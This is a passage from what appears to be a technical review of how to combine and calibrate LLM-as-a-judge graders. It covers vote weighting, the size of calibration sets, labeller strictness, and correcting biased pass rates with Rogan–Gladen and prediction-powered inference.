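where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, θ is the item's quality, α is the grader's reliability and βₖ is its threshold for the score k. A lenient grader has low thresholds, while a grader that scores at random has an α near zero and hardly affects the result. AGORA estimates all these figures without labels, by an EM procedure like Dawid and Skene's. If the graders rate several qualities, it also learns how those qualities are related, so a rating for coherence can help to estimate relevance.

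Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five models, using human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. AGORA raised the rank correlation with the human ratings by 0.005 to 0.027 compared with a plain average. Accounting for different thresholds alone changed the correlation by only −0.002 to +0.009. Also accounting for reliability raised it by a further 0.004 to 0.015. Under the Rasch model, thresholds should have little effect when every grader has scored every item, as was the case here.

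AGORA needs fewer items than Dawid–Skene because it uses the order of the scores. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene must estimate 20 separate probabilities for each grader, while the comparable version of AGORA estimates five parameters. For pass/fail verdicts, both methods estimate two parameters per grader, and Ahn proves that the advantage disappears.

### Learning weights from labels

Labels can be used to learn when to trust which grader. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on human scores to weight six models differently for each item. The network takes as input the probability that each model assigned to every possible score, so it can distinguish a confident 4 from a 4 that was nearly a 3. Averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale, the weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 for equal weights.

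Much of that gain didn't require separate weights for each item. Fixed weights that reduced the influence of graders with large or strongly correlated errors reached 0.341, as did the best single grader in each combination. JudgeMoE's lead over both could have been due to chance. Over a wider set of 16 combinations, JudgeMoE beat the best of the six graders by a statistically significant 0.039, but its 0.025 lead over the fixed weights was not significant.

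Adding a good grader can make learned weights perform worse. COMET, a program that scores translations, had a rank correlation of 0.433 with human scores on its own. When Liu and colleagues added it to a panel of language models, JudgeMoE's correlation fell from 0.247 to 0.162. Labelled validation items showed that COMET should be used alone.

Labels can also help to interpret repeated votes from one model. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had models compare two answers several times, with ties allowed. How readily a model declares a tie depends on the prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 12.4% of its verdicts with one prompt and 37.6% with a slightly different one. A tie therefore means little until the evaluator knows how often the model declares ties.

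Their method first reduces the votes to two figures, the margin between the answers and the share of ties. It then fits three parameters on a small calibration set to turn these figures into probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie. Finally, it chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistaken tie.

With 12 votes per comparison from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calibrated method reduced the average error by between 6% and 49% compared with a majority vote on eight sets. On a test of factual accuracy, going from four votes to 12 raised the majority vote's error from 0.615 to 0.647 but lowered the calibrated method's from 0.487 to 0.451. This fits the earlier finding that extra runs reinforce a model's usual mistakes, and suggests that most of the benefit came from learning how to interpret the votes rather than from collecting more of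 them.

A simpler use of labels is to find the weakest graders and drop them. Li argues against this when the goal is a reliable probability rather than only a verdict. In theory, an extra grader can never make an ideally calibrated forecast worse, because its vote can be ignored. Even a poor grader may help by disagreeing on difficult items, which is a reason to make the forecast less confident.

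Li's experiments show that dropping graders can improve the verdicts. On 350 pairs of answers, a vote of all 38 graders with log-odds weights was right 73.9% of the time, while the same method with only the three most accurate graders was right 80.3% of the time. But after Li used labels to recalibrate the probabilities, the full panel did better than the best five graders, with an average loss of 0.016 compared with 0.019. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

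These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. A wrong verdict has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 requires at least 97.7% of the verdicts to be right. Recalibration rescales the panel's score and would rarely raise accuracy from 73.9% to 97.7%. Nearly all the pairs may have had the same correct label, which would let the calibrator do well by learning to predict that label. The theoretical argument for keeping weak graders still holds, but these losses are poor evidence for it until someone explains the mismatch.

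### Conflicting claims about the gain

The gains in this table come from different tasks and have different baselines, so their sizes aren't directly comparable:

| Method | Main assumption | Labels needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent once the true label is fixed | None | −15 to +10.5 points of accuracy over a majority vote |
| Label-free reliability weights | The same, with one reliability figure per model | None | +9.3 points over a majority vote |
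| CARE | The strongest shared influence is quality | None | 5% to 33% less error than a plain average of scores |
| AGORA | Errors are independent once quality is fixed, and scores are ordered | None | +0.005 to +0.027 in rank correlation over a plain average |
| VoirDire | Rewrites change style but not quality | Some, for tuning | 7.4% less error, or +2.2 points, over the best existing method |
| JudgeMoE | The best weights vary by item in a way that labels can teach | Many, for training | +0.079 in rank correlation over equal weights |
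| Calibrating all graders | Labels show how to interpret even weak graders | Some, for calibration | Lower reported loss than the best five graders |
| Distribution-calibrated votes | New votes behave like those in the calibration set | A small set | 6% to 49% less error than a majority vote |

Kohli tested whether better ways of combining the votes could close the accuracy gap between the nine-model panel and independent graders, and reached a much less hopeful conclusion. The most that any stable method closed was 10.5% of the gap, which Kohli rounds up to "at most 11%". Dawid–Skene did this on AlphaNLI by raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, but on the main test it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

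Weighting the graders by accuracy, which requires labels, closed less than 1% of the gap on the main test because the graders were about equally accurate and so had almost equal weights. The four largest weights add up to 2.78 and the other five to 3.30, so even the four best graders together could not outvote the other five.

Rozza and colleagues' large gain doesn't contradict this result, because their nine models differed much more in quality. A majority vote was right on 63.0% of the questions and the best single model on 75.0%, so identifying the better models could help a lot. Weights raised the panel's accuracy to 72.3% when estimated without labels and to 73.0% when estimated with them. Most of the questions also had four options, so mistaken models could disagree with one another. The large gain also fits Ahn's theory, which predicts that weights improve more on a plain average as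 graders differ more in reliability.

The claims about CARE conflict. Kohli argues that methods for modelling shared influences would face the same limit, partly because models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than others. But Kohli didn't test CARE, and models from different companies may share the influences it looks for, such as a preference for long answers. Ahn tested CARE and found smaller benefits than Zhao and colleagues had. With only 50 items, it was no better than a plain average on any of the three benchmarks, and with all the items it was slightly better on each. Ahn also used a different panel and measure. Zhao and colleagues measured the size of the errors in scores, which depends on leniency, while Ahn measured rank correlation, which a constant offset doesn't affect. No one has yet run CARE on Kohli's data.

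Kohli also claims that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from a panel worth 2.2 independent votes. The formula for effective votes doesn't support that claim, because it describes an average with equal weights. Suppose two graders' scores have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The error in their plain average has a variance of 2.05, compared with 1 for the better grader alone. Taking four thirds of the better grader's score and subtracting one third of the other's lowers the variance to 0.8, because the subtraction cancels part of the error they share.

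Kohli tried weights of this kind, calculated from the correlations between the graders' errors. They closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, and gave small gains on two other sets. But they lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, and Kohli excluded the weights from the 11% figure because they were unstable. Correlated votes can therefore contain more information than a majority vote uses, but extracting it requires labels and accurate estimates of how the graders' errors are related.

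## How does a calibration set reveal leniency, and how large must it be?

A calibration set reveals leniency because its reference labels can be used to calculate a grader's false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable items it passes. The number of unacceptable items in the set therefore matters more than the total. About 100 of them are enough to measure the false-pass rate to within 10 percentage points. When unacceptable items are rare, a random sample may need more than 1,300 items to contain that many.

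### From a sample to a table of error rates

The evaluator first draws items at random from the outputs that the graders will judge, so that the set has the same mix of work and faults. People then label each item without seeing the graders' verdicts, because a labeller who knows that a grader passed an item may look less hard for a fault and repeat the grader's mistake. Finally, every grader judges every item, using the prompt and settings it will have in actual use, and the evaluator counts the passes.

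Suppose the evaluator draws 200 items from the running example, of which 120 turn out to be acceptable and 80 unacceptable. The expected counts, rounded to whole items, are:

| Grader or rule | Passes among 120 acceptable | 95% interval | Passes among 80 unacceptable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 118 | 94–100% | 40 | 39–61% |
| B | 108 | 83–94% | 16 | 13–30% |
| C (strict) | 84 | 61–78% | 4 | 2–12% |
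| Unanimity | 74 | 53–70% | 0 | 0–5% |
| Majority | 116 | 92–99% | 10 | 7–21% |
| Any one passes | 120 | 97–100% | 50 | 52–72% |

Eighty unacceptable items are enough here to rank the three graders by leniency. With real graders, the evaluator fills in the last three rows by applying each rule to the verdicts already collected. This requires no extra grading and, unlike a calculation from the graders' separate error rates, doesn't assume that their errors are independent.

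Running all the graders on the same items also makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose one grader catches 25 of 100 unacceptable items and another catches the same 25 plus 15 more. The 15-point difference has a standard error of 3.6 points. If each grader had judged a different set of 100 unacceptable items, the standard error would be 6.5 points.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A lenient grader can still have high accuracy when most items are acceptable. If 7.5% of the items are unacceptable, as in Jain and colleagues' student feedback, a grader that goes from catching a quarter of them to half raises its accuracy by only 1.9 points. On 200 items, an accuracy of about 91% has a standard error of 2 points, so the evaluator could easily miss the improvement.

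In Zhu's test, the checklist grader that overlooked the missing expansion valve ticked 10.4% of the absent points but was wrong on 4.7% of all the points it checked. Nearly half of the points were absent. If only 7.5% had been absent, the same error rates would have made the grader wrong on 0.9% of all points.

Statistics that need no labels can be even less informative. Zhu also computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the points on a test separate strong answers from weak ones. KR-20 was 0.522 on the grader's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have produced almost the same value. In simulations that held the grader's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

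### How many unacceptable items?

If a grader catches a share r of n unacceptable items, the standard error of that share is

√[r(1 − r) / n]

A random sample of 200 items with 7.5% unacceptable contains about 15 failures. If the grader catches 25% of failures, the standard error of its estimated catch rate is 11 percentage points. If it caught 4 of the 15, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 52%, too wide to distinguish a grader that misses nearly all failures from one that catches half. With 100 failures, the standard error falls to 4 points, and the interval for 25 catches is about 18% to 34%. But a random sample would need about 1,330 items to contain 100 failures.

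The formula assumes that the items are independent, and related items provide less information. Zhu's grader marked many answers to the same few questions, and 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist points. Zhu therefore computed intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single points. The interval for the share of absent points that the grader ticked was 5.5% to 15.5%. Treating every point as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 8% to 13%.

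Published minimums can be too low for measuring leniency. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for comparing averages in tests that combine human labels with a grader's scores. If 7.5% of items are unacceptable, 30 random items would contain about two failures, too few to estimate a false-pass rate with any useful precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which also combines human and model ratings, takes a more flexible approach and calculates how many human labels are needed to reach a target precision.

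An evaluator could also do without a grader by having people label a random sample of the outputs and reporting the share they find acceptable. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same labels to measure a grader's error rates, and find that the more precise option depends partly on how accurate the grader is. If the grader is poor, the estimate from people's labels alone may be better.

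### Adding failures and borderline items

Because the calibration set is short of failures, evaluators often look for more among likely failures, such as items that a grader has failed. This reduces the number of labels needed but distorts the error rates unless the evaluator corrects for the selection.

Suppose a system has produced 8,000 outputs, 600 of them unacceptable, and a grader passes 96% of the acceptable ones and catches 25% of the others. The evaluator labels 200 of the outputs it failed and 200 of those it passed:

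| Grader's verdict | Outputs | Labelled | Unacceptable among the labelled | Outputs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 446 | 200 | 67 | 2.2 |
| Pass | 7,554 | 200 | 12 | 37.8 |

Multiplying the counts by the weights in the last column gives about 149 failures caught and 453 missed, so the grader catches an estimated 25% of failures. The unweighted counts, 67 caught out of 79, would give 85%, which is too high because each labelled pass stands for about 17 times as many outputs as each labelled fail. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 6 points, compared with 8 points for 400 items drawn at random. The improvement is modest because the estimate still depends on the 12 failures among the passes, which each have a large weight.

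With a panel, the evaluator can also label extra borderline items, meaning those on which the votes split. These items show how the graders' standards differ, but a set made up mostly of them will make every grader look less accurate than it is in use. To correct for this, the evaluator must know how often each vote pattern occurs in the full set and weight the results to match.

Evaluators can also create failures by planting faults in good work, which makes the reference labels almost no extra work. Zhu built checklist answers this way, usually replacing each point to be left out with a similar sentence about something else. But graders may find planted faults easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The kind of planted fault also matters, since Zhou and Lin's fact-checking panel unanimously missed changed numbers far more often than swapped names. A false-pass rate measured on planted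 faults is therefore best kept separate from one measured on real output.

### A set built around disagreement

For example, AURA-Eval, a benchmark of how safely AI agents act, has a calibration set of 243 responses. Shang and colleagues first sampled 251 responses so that the five graders' votes ranged from unanimous to tied and every label was represented. Six people agreed on the definitions, and then three of them labelled each response blind.

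All three people agreed on 165 of the kept responses, two of three agreed on 67, and all three gave different labels on the other 11. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases but left the original labels on record, so the final answers didn't inflate the measured agreement between people. Four of the eight dropped responses came from scenarios in which the user's request was unclear. Shang and colleagues removed those scenarios from the benchmark, so the labelling also improved the test.

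The panel's 76.5% accuracy needs reweighting before it is applied to the whole benchmark, because split votes were so common in the sample. The panel was 97.7% accurate on unanimous items and 63.6% accurate on split ones, so it would be right about 81% of the time if half of the votes in ordinary use were unanimous, and about 89% if three quarters were. To tell whether the panel was lenient, an evaluator would need to know how many unsafe actions it called safe and how many safe ones it called unsafe, which neither overall figure would show.

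Shang and colleagues then used the calibration set to choose a cheaper panel. They tried all ten combinations of three graders, and the most accurate, GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 78.4% of the items where it reached a verdict. They chose the panel with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o. That panel was right on 74.7% but had fewer ties and more unanimous votes.

### Choosing a rule on one part and testing it on another

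An evaluator who tries many panels or rules and reports the best one's score will usually overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten panels each had a true accuracy of 74% and their errors were unrelated. On 240 items, the best of them would score about 78% by luck. Shang and colleagues' ten panels shared members, so luck would have had less effect, and they didn't pick the top scorer. Still, they chose their panel and measured its accuracy on the same items.

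The remedy is to split the calibration set, choosing the rule on one part and measuring its error rates on the other. The wording of a grader's prompt should also be tuned on separate data, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises.

Methods that learn weights also need labels for fitting them. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) suggests using a quarter of the labels to decide which graders to try first, half to fit the methods of combining them, and a quarter to choose a method. The paper's experiments used a separate set of labels for the final test. A k-of-n rule has nothing to fit, so it needs labels only for choosing and testing.

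The more candidates an evaluator tries, the more labels the choice requires. In the worst case, the loss from choosing the wrong one among m candidates with n labels grows in proportion to

√(log m / n)

Trying 42 candidates instead of three therefore takes about 3.4 times as many labels for the same protection.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how complex a rule a given number of labels can support. The most flexible rule is a lookup table with a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts. Seven graders that each pass or fail an item can produce 128 patterns, and a small calibration set will contain few or no examples of many of them. Simpler methods, such as averages and weighted votes, had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on how six graders' verdicts combined, once there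 were enough labels to cover the patterns. On real grading tasks, an evaluator with a few hundred labels has little reason to start with anything more complex than a vote or a weighted vote.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Labelling mistakes distort the error rate most for the rarer kind of item. Suppose 925 of 1,000 items are acceptable and the labellers wrongly reject 5% of them, or about 46, while labelling the 75 unacceptable items correctly. The set then has 121 items labelled unacceptable, 46 of them wrongly. A perfect grader would pass those 46 and appear to have a false-pass rate of 38%. Grader B would appear to have a rate of 47% instead of 20%.

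Labellers who accept bad items do less harm than those who reject good ones. If they accept 15 of the 75 bad items and make no other errors, B's true-pass rate appears to be 89% instead of 90%. When bad work is rare, a second opinion is therefore most valuable on the items marked unacceptable.

Rechecking the labels a grader disagrees with, plus a random sample of those it agrees with, would give a fairer picture of the grader than rechecking the disagreements alone. The disagreements reveal labelling mistakes that count against the grader but not those that count in its favour, such as a bad item that both the labeller and the grader passed.

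### Strict and lenient labellers

Even careful labellers can apply different standards. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam in which students chat with one language model while a second, hidden model grades them on a four-level scale. In a small course on AI, the hidden model gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. Claude Fable 5 later graded the finished transcripts and gave the top grade to two.

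GPT-5.2, the model that had graded the exam, was much stricter when it read the finished transcripts, as was Claude Fable 5. The gap from the original grades was therefore not simply a difference in strictness between the two models. The two models' new grades matched exactly in 65% of cases, while each set matched the original grades in only about a third. During the exam, GPT-5.2 had updated its assessment after every message, and it seems to have given too much credit for answers that students produced only after detailed hints.

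To find out who was right, Challen and Zilles each graded the same ten transcripts without seeing the models' grades. They agreed exactly on six and were within one level on nine. On the tenth, one gave the top grade and the other the second lowest. One had averaged the grades for the parts of the exam, while the other had followed the stated policy of using the weakest part. Applying one policy to both sets of grades halved the disagreement. Most of the remaining disagreement came from how strictly each judged whether a student had needed prompting.

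One author graded more leniently than both models did in their later grades, and the other, who had written the rubric, graded more strictly and closer to the models. If the lenient author's grades were the reference labels, the later graders would look too strict, whereas the strict author's grades would make the original grader look too lenient. Ten transcripts, chosen partly because the models disagreed about them, can't show which standard is better, but they show that a written rule for combining grades can remove much of the apparent difference in strictness.

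Where such differences remain, an evaluator can estimate them with the many-facet Rasch model, this time with people as the graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) did this in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, using 15 trained people's ratings of news article summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

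T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, but after the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to strict raters, but most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the statistical model to each source separately, because a joint version couldn't be estimated. Separately fitted scales may not share a zero point, so the new ranking may partly reflect the method. They call the results a proof of concept.

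As with models, the labellers must share items, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five labellers per item. Even then, the method measures each labeller's strictness only relative to the others. If the whole group is too lenient, the corrected labels will also be too lenient.

### What a small set can and cannot correct

For scores, a few dozen labelled items can already remove most of a constant offset. After finding that 12 models differed by up to 219 points in how strictly they marked Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli tested several corrections, each based on a small set of "anchor" essays with human marks. The simplest adds the same number of points to every mark. A second also stretches or shrinks the marks to match the spread of the human ones, and a third matches the two sets of marks percentile by percentile. Sunkavalli then measured the typical error (the root mean square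 error, averaged over the models) on 400 other essays, repeating the test with 200 random splits:

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile matching | 100 | 178 |

With ten calibration essays, a constant shift achieved about three quarters of its possible improvement, and with 30 it achieved nearly all of it. Percentile matching did worse because 100 essays are too few to learn all the details it needs.

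The correction mattered most at a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap models, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. A constant shift based on 100 anchors reduced that to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The shifted marks still misclassified 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

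Anchoring left most of the typical error. A constant shift can't undo scale compression or make a model rank essays as people do, and some of the remaining error comes from imperfections in the human marks.

The offsets also did not carry over to other conditions. When the models gave the same Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their strictness changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the model. These tests of remedies weren't part of Sunkavalli's original plan, so they are more exploratory than the findings on strictness.

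### When to renew the set

Some changes make only the measured error rates out of date, while others affect the labels or the items too:

| What has changed | What the evaluator needs to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's version, prompt or settings | Run the grader again on the same labelled items |
| The rubric or the standard for passing | Relabel the items, then run every grader again |
| The task | Draw and label new items |
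| The system whose outputs are being graded | Draw and label a sample of the new system's outputs |

Detecting a change in strictness between two versions of a grader requires no new labels. Sunkavalli tested how many essays an evaluator must mark again to notice such a change. Comparing the old and new marks on 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The smallest change, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays. Twenty can be enough because both versions mark the same essays, so differences in essay quality don't affect the comparison.

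Pass/fail verdicts need larger sets because most of them won't change. Even if every changed verdict goes in the same direction, at least six must change before the shift is significant at the 5% level in a simple two-sided test. A new version of the grader that passes an extra 5% of items would produce six changes in about 120 items, on average, so detecting the shift reliably would take more items.

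After detecting a change, the evaluator has to recalibrate before comparing old results with new ones. In Sunkavalli's data, anchoring Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on 100 essays each reduced the false 133-point decline between them to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points either way in 95% of cases. Hosted models can also change without notice, so Sunkavalli recommends grading a fixed set on a regular schedule.

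Calibrating for a new system under test takes more work, because the system may make mistakes that the grader is less able to detect. The graders of database queries, for example, were much better at judging some models' queries than others'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers sharing one calibration set between two systems, which halves the labelling. It recommends first using some of the available labels to check how well the grader distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs on each system.

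A set also needs new items when someone discovers a kind of mistake that it doesn't contain. Challen and Zilles tested their exam on 11 simulated students, each a language model told what to know and how to behave. The topic was an invented scientific method, so a model playing a weak student couldn't draw on real knowledge. Rerunning this test during the course caught a prompt change that had altered the weaker students' grades. But the grader was too lenient with real students, even though it had graded all 11 simulated students correctly before any real student used the system.

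The 11 did not include a student who knew everything but revealed it only one fact at a time, in reply to specific questions. Challen and Zilles added such a student after the course. By their rubric, it deserved at most the second-highest grade, but the original grader gave it the highest.

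## Can a biased pass rate be corrected?

An evaluator can correct a biased pass rate by using the grader's error rates to estimate the true rate, or by measuring the grader's average error on labelled items and subtracting it. Both methods need the grader to behave the same way on the labelled items as on the rest, though they differ in what has to match. Both work poorly with a weak grader.

### Working backwards from the error rates

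Write b for the base rate, t for the true-pass rate and f for the false-pass rate. The earlier formula for the pass rate p then rearranges to p = f + b(t − f). Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (t − f)

In words, the true share of acceptable items is the pass rate minus the false-pass rate, divided by the discrimination, J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. On the running example it gives the same answer for every grader:

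| Grader | Pass rate | False-pass rate | Discrimination | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 78.8% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 60% |
| B | 62% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 60% |
| C (strict) | 44% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Majority | 62.8% | 0.125 | 0.838 | 60% |

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates exactly can therefore correct for its leniency. In practice, the evaluator estimates those rates from a calibration set, and errors in the estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the evaluator measures A's false-pass rate as 0.42 instead of 0.50, the corrected rate is 0.368/0.56, or 65.7%. If the evaluator measures it as 0.58, the corrected rate is 52%. With 80 unacceptable items in the calibration set, the measured false-pass rate will be off by at least 0.08 about one time in seven.

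A small error in f shifts the corrected rate by about (1 − b)/J times the error, and a small error in t shifts it by about b/J times the error. Errors in the true-pass rate t therefore matter more when most items are acceptable. For example, if 95% of items are acceptable and B is the grader, misjudging t by 2 points shifts the corrected rate by about 2.7 points, while misjudging f by 8 points shifts it by only 0.6 points.

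With very few labels, the formula can return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether the items that AI recommenders suggested were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three labelled items were missing from it, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The formula also reveals little when a grader finds no faults, as happened in one batch that *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined. The paper concludes that no reweighting can recover the true rate from such a batch. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can still set an upper limit on the fault rate. If a grader catches one fault in five and flags none of 100 outputs, up to about 15% of the system's outputs could be faulty (at 95% confidence).

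The corrected figure also depends on the standard used by whoever supplied the labels. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a model classified 23.3% of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency as educational. The correction lowered this to 19.5% when it used the study's final reference labels. It gave 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's.

### The interval, and which items to label

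Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that covers both sources of chance error, the items being graded and the calibration set. Suppose the grader judges n items, and the calibration set has m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable items. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² t(1 − t)/m₁] / J²

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to those behind the pass rate. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. The additions matter most when a grader makes no mistakes of one kind on a small calibration set, since that doesn't prove it never makes them.

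One simulation used a grader with a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.3, with 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the actual pass rate, except at a few base rates where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every base rate.

Correcting a biased pass rate widens its confidence interval. In a test on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two conditions of an experiment separately. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the corrected rates couldn't establish which condition scored higher.

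An evaluator who can choose what kinds of item to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues' rule for graders with low error rates is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[f / (1 − t)]

They suggest first labelling a pilot batch, for example ten items of each kind, and using the resulting error rates to divide up the remaining labels. With 200 labels, the rule assigns 115 to unacceptable items for the lenient grader A, 93 for B and 68 for the strict grader C. A random sample would contain about 80 unacceptable items. For A with 1,000 graded items, using the rule instead of a random sample narrows the interval from ±11.0 points to ±10.0. The rule is rough for A because A's false-pass rate is so high. The best number under the variance formula itself is about 141 unacceptable items, which would give ±9.8.

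If people instead label 200 randomly chosen items and find 60% acceptable, their labels alone give an interval of ±6.8 points, narrower than the corrected interval for A, B or C. Lee and colleagues calculate that the correction can do better only if the grader is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable items and can judge an unlimited number of them. A grader that is right 90% of the time helps only if the base rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

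### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labelled items only to measure error rates. If those items are a random sample of the set being graded, they also show directly what share is acceptable, and the correction ignores this. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of it. For grader A, the steps are:

1. Average the verdicts on the unlabelled items. A passes 78.8% of 1,000.
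2. Measure the average error on the labelled items. Of 200, people accept 120 (60%) and A passes 158 (79%), so A is 19 points too high.
3. Subtract the error. The estimate is 78.8 − 19 = 59.8%.

The steps never separate false passes from false fails, so they work equally well for scores.

The same estimate can be written as people's average on the labelled items plus an adjustment:

estimate = share acceptable among labelled items + w × (pass rate on unlabelled items − pass rate on labelled items)

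With a weight w of 1, this is ordinary PPI. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for m labelled and n unlabelled items the best weight is

w = n/(n + m) × b(1 − b)J / [p(1 − p)]

The second factor is how much more likely an item is to be acceptable when the grader passes it than when the grader fails it. Items that B passes have a 540/620, or 87%, chance of being acceptable, and items that B fails have a 60/380, or 16%, chance. The difference is 0.71, which gives a weight of 0.59 with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. If a grader's verdicts carry no information, the difference and the weight are both zero, and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

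The Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same equation with w = 1/J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives this by solving for the weight PPI++ would need to reuse another system's labels without bias. So the methods differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when a grader passes a larger share of the unlabelled items than of the labelled ones. For A, the weight is about 2.1 under Rogan–Gladen, 1 under PPI and 0.58 under PPI++.

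Which reaction is right depends on what went wrong in the labelled sample:

| Labelled sample of 200 | People accept | A passes | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes 34 of the 80 unacceptable items, instead of 40 | 60% | 76% | 65.0% | 62.8% | 61.6% |
| The sample has 130 acceptable items, instead of 120 | 65% | 81% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 63.7% |

Giving the grader's verdicts a large weight corrects for a sample with an unlucky mix of items, but it also magnifies any chance error in measuring the grader's accuracy. PPI++ uses a smaller weight, which balances these two effects best on average.

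### Which correction is more precise?

For the running example, the formulas give these 95% intervals with 200 randomly chosen labelled items and 1,000 others. The labels alone would give ±6.8 points.

| Grader | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±11.0 | ±6.4 | ±5.8 |
| B | ±8.0 | ±6.0 | ±5.2 |
| C | ±9.4 | ±6.6 | ±5.5 |
| Majority | ±5.5 | ±4.8 | ±4.3 |

The majority vote does best under every method, so a good panel remains useful even when the evaluator plans to correct its pass rate.

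Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that no other method in a broad class can beat PPI++ for pass/fail verdicts. In their simulations, the intervals from all the corrections contained the true rate about as often as intended, although Rogan–Gladen's were often wider than necessary when there were few labels. With a grader that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of item, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

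They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons. A tenth of each set served as the calibration set, and the intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time:

| Method | How often the interval contained the true rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
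| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

These graders had a discrimination of only 0.14 to 0.46. A tenth of each set is 41 to 49 labels, and averaging that many would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ was clearly the best correction, but with graders this weak it doesn't seem to have improved on using the labels alone.

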